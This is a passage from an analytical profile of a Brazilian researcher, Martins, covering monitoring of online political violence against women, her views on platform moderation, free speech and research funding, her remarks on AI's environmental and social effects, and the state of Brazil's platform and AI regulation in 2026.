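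Other groups have found similar problems. Democracy Reporting International's *Gender-Based Violence on X and YouTube in the São Paulo Mayoral Election*, written with contributions from FGV's law department, found that women were the main targets of online violence from the start of the campaign. Instituto Alziras' *Monitor de Violência Política de Gênero e Raça 2025* concluded that the 2021 law and related reforms had not made politics safe enough for women. MonitorA had reached a similar conclusion after the first general election held under the law.

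The network behind MonitorA also continued working without Martins. In *Regime de ameaça*, Paulino, Araújo and colleagues (2025) studied online political violence by gender and race for the Instituto Marielle Franco, named after the Rio councillor murdered in 2018. InternetLab and AzMina were partners, and the authors included Ana Carolina Araújo and Vilela but not Martins.

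## Public views on platforms, regulation and AI

In her 2025 interview with Fundação Tide Setubal, a Brazilian philanthropic foundation, Martins argued that users cannot count on technology companies' own rules to protect them, and that civil society and academics should help oversee regulation. Meta had recently announced the end of its US fact-checking programme. It had also closed its equity and inclusion initiatives and opposed efforts by Brazil and the European Union to regulate it.

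### Two ideas of free speech

When the interviewer asked whether companies were distorting free speech to make discrimination seem normal, Martins said that people in the United States take free speech to include some of what Brazilians would treat as hate speech. She said studies she supervised at InternetLab had shown this difference. She also thinks Brazil's dictatorships kept the country from reaching a consensus on what free speech is.

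The idea of hate speech spread in Brazil mainly around the 2010s, when the large platforms arrived in force, and it followed their terms of use. Meta and Google, both American companies, wrote rules meant to apply equally in the United States, Brazil or Kenya. Martins calls it an imposition when a company stretches its definition of free speech, because this brings an American idea into a country with a different constitution.

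In her own history of the term, the earlier and more protective rules also came from American companies, which complicates that complaint. But those rules fitted Brazilian law better. The 1988 constitution makes racism a crime, so Brazilians who object to the new rules can appeal to national law as well as to a company's old policy.

Martins also sees a struggle over these ideas within the United States. She cites Donald Trump's use of the phrase "I have a dream" to provoke people who defend the rights of Black people. Brazil had similar fights over the meaning of words under Jair Bolsonaro. She concludes that the social agreements of recent years were fragile and do not survive the rise of an authoritarian leader, as she describes Trump.

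### Protection that depends on the owner

According to Martins, many theorists think platforms have become powerful enough to challenge national sovereignty, and some countries struggle to stand up to them. But she says this power sometimes helped people, because in some places the terms of use recognised the rights of marginalised groups more fully than the constitution and local laws did. She gives no example, but in a country that criminalises gay relationships, a platform's ban on homophobic abuse might protect a gay user better than the police would.

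Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 showed how easily users could lose that protection. He dismissed content moderators and changed the company's approach to free speech. Martins concluded that nobody should trust a company because of who owns it, since the owner can change. Meta and Google then changed course without being sold. Google, for instance, removed dates marking Black and LGBTQIA+ history from its calendar.

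Martins's account of who controls the rules is convincing, but it may overstate how much the old rules achieved. MonitorA found that women candidates faced daily abuse on Twitter in 2020, two years before Musk bought it. Martins partly allows for this by saying only that the terms of use tried to protect these groups to some extent. A written rule at least gives users something to appeal to when a company enforces it badly, but these groups probably lost less protection in practice than the change in the rules suggests.

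### Who should oversee the rules

Martins finds it hard to accept either self-regulation alone or state regulation alone. She wants civil society and academics to check how regulation works in practice. In the interview, she explains her distrust of companies better than her distrust of the state. The Bolsonaro government's 2021 attempt to restrict content moderation is one reason to distrust state regulation, since a regulator under that government's control might have done the same.

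Martins sees no way forward except to strengthen the existing coalitions for digital rights. She also wants human rights groups outside the field to join them, because platforms now affect so much of daily life. Women in politics need to use platforms without facing constant abuse, and other people depend on them for work or study. When the interviewer mentioned research led by Rosana Pinheiro-Machado on people who use Instagram for work, Martins replied that moving to another platform would solve only part of the problem.

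Her proposal does not specify whether the outsiders could only inspect data and publish criticism or could overturn decisions. Carlos Afonso, a founding member of the Brazilian internet committee CGI.br, described a similar weakness in the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting of governments, companies and civil society. He said in a 2025 discussion with Martins, which CGI.br later published, that the forum can look for consensus each year but cannot decide anything.

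CGI.br comes closer to shared oversight. Of its 21 members in February 2026, four represented non-profit organisations and three represented science and technology researchers. But its job is to coordinate the internet in Brazil, not to supervise Meta. Any new body would also have to deal with conflicts of interest, since technology companies have funded some of the groups most qualified to join it, including InternetLab.

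### The danger to lawful speech

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, defended the company's changes in January 2025 as a return to free expression. In the video announcing them, he argued that complex moderation systems make mistakes, and that wrongly removing even 1% of posts would censor millions of people. He also said secret courts in Latin America could order companies to quietly take posts down. Meta's interest in moderating less does not make his argument about mistakes wrong.

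MonitorA's data support him on this point. Every tweet in the 2022 sample about trans candidates contained a listed term, and a platform that deleted them all would have removed about eleven harmless tweets for each offensive one. Platforms use better tools than a list of words, but InternetLab's article on drag queens raised concerns about those tools too. Mistaken removals can therefore hurt the people moderation is supposed to protect.

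Martins does not discuss mistaken removals in the interview, but two replies follow from her position. Outside researchers could check what companies and courts wrongly take down as well as what they leave up. She also describes platforms as a kind of civic space, so abuse that drives women out of it restricts speech too. An even more practical reply is the distinction between attacks and insults that she helped write for MonitorA in 2022, which would let voters keep calling a candidate a liar.

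Better oversight can show whether a company applies a rule correctly, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks Brazil's limits on speech are too broad. Martins favours those limits, though the interview covers their history more than the arguments for them.

### Research, data and money

Martins thinks campaigners need research to prove their claims, especially in a society where more and more people deny established facts. In November 2024 she attended a meeting in Colombia where researchers from across Latin America discussed how to keep working through a "data blackout", the loss of access to information from platforms. She said online research is neither cheap nor easy and takes technical knowledge.

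Martins argues that researchers in the humanities, not only engineers and data scientists, can and should study technology, and that society as a whole should take an interest in it. In MonitorA, for example, a program could collect the tweets, but people who followed Brazilian politics had to explain why users were calling a candidate "Peppa".

She asks philanthropic foundations to prioritize this research and fund non-profits and academics to do it. She says they should also fund places where people from different sectors can plan joint action. She would connect the work to other urgent subjects such as climate denial, because changes in content moderation may help false climate claims spread. This would give environmental groups their own reason to care about a platform's rules.

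A larger grant might have covered X's prices for MonitorA's 2024 study, but it could not have given the researchers access to Meta's data. That would take a decision by Meta or a law requiring access.

Martins was also asking a foundation to fund her own field, and foundations already paid for most of InternetLab's work. Her argument about costs is still sound, but foundations, like companies, can influence which subjects researchers choose.

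### Artificial intelligence

Martins was one of five speakers at an online panel on 9 December 2024, according to Inter-American Dialogue's *The Challenges of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to the Rule of Law* (2024). The Dialogue organised the panel with Luminate, one of InternetLab's funders. The programme included the use of AI in policing and court decisions, and a forthcoming Luminate report on how people in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico saw AI's effect on democracy. These subjects were for the whole panel and are not evidence of Martins's own views.

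She gave some of those views on 23 July 2025 at a school of internet governance in Itapecerica da Serra, near São Paulo. CGI.br published the discussion in its March 2026 volume on gender, race and diversity. The moderator, journalist Helton Simões Gomes, asked how companies' business models had made the internet so unequal.

Martins first explained how she came to study the internet. After her work on Leci Brandão, she was a little tired of studying race, which also affected her as a Black woman, so she turned to violence against women. She wanted to know how Brazilians had begun to talk about "abusive relationships" as well as "domestic violence". The newer term had come from the United States and spread through blogs, translated books, evangelical websites and magazine stories about celebrity couples. Women also discussed it in Facebook groups, some with more than 13,000 members. So much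 of the conversation was happening online that she ended up studying how the internet affected feminist movements.

Her interest in AI's environmental effects is more recent. She left InternetLab at the start of 2025 and joined Fundación Multitudes soon after enrolling in a postgraduate course on managing the climate crisis. She told the panel that nobody can discuss regulating AI without considering its environmental impact, and that concerns people once had about forests and mining now apply to data centres.

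As an example, she cited a projection, without naming its source, that by 2027 AI will use more than half as much water as the United Kingdom does in a year. Such comparisons can be misleading because data centres and power stations can return most of the water they take in.

Martins also connected AI to inequality between countries and between men and women. She said that platforms use data from the Global South, that algorithms can be biased, and that people do not use the technology equally. She had recently read an article that found women used generative AI 20% less than men. The figure does not explain the gap. Some women may lack access or training, while others may distrust the tools or have little use for them, and each cause would call for a different response.

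She also said that inviting governments, companies and non-profits to take part in decisions is not enough if the people they send do not reflect Brazil's population. She asked how many Black employees platforms had dismissed in recent years, including people she used to meet at international conferences. She added that discussions of AI governance can draw attention away from related problems such as energy poverty, which she said affects women more.

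Martins's remarks make a good case for discussing environmental and social harms together, but she did not propose specific rules for AI, such as what limits a data centre should face or how a company should test for bias. Another speaker, the Indigenous researcher Ray Baniwa, described a more hopeful use of AI. Indigenous teachers, students and researchers are working with the University of São Paulo to recover Baré, a language that colonisation wiped out. The project does not address Martins's concerns about water or data, but it shows that people in the groups she worries about can also use AI for their own purposes.

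### Brazilian regulation in late 2026

In June 2025, a few months after the Tide Setubal interview, Brazil's Supreme Court widened platforms' liability for users' posts. Under the Marco Civil da Internet, the country's 2014 internet law, platforms were generally liable only if they disobeyed a court order to remove a post. They can now also be liable for ignoring complaints about many kinds of illegal post, and for systemic failures to deal with especially serious content, including incitement to racism and hatred of women. For defamation, platforms are still liable only if they disobey a court order, which gives criticism of politicians some protection.

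Congress has been slower. The Chamber of Deputies has discussed a bill on digital markets, and speakers asked for changes, according to the Chamber's *Debatedores pedem mudanças em projeto que regula mercados digitais*.

Sessionize's *Gender-Based Digital Violence* lists Martins for a session on a model law, or template that countries can adapt, to prevent and punish digital violence against women. The Organization of American States adopted it in 2025. The session was to compare the model law with laws and proposals across the Global South, and to cover gaps in enforcement.

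Brazil still had no general AI law at the start of October 2026. The Senate had approved the main bill, PL 2338/2023, but the Chamber was still discussing it along with 37 attached proposals, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). In June, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate. The deputy responsible for the bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was then writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the elections. Companies still had to meet the electoral court's strict requirements for the campaign, as Startupi reported in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

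A narrower bill, on the rights of consumers who deal with AI, comes closer to Martins's concern about biased algorithms. The Chamber's science and technology committee approved it in June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). People could have their data deleted and ask a human to review an automated decision, and audits would look for algorithmic discrimination. Senado Notícias reported that two other bills before Congress would set rules for AI in the public sector and use AI to monitor people who have attacked women.
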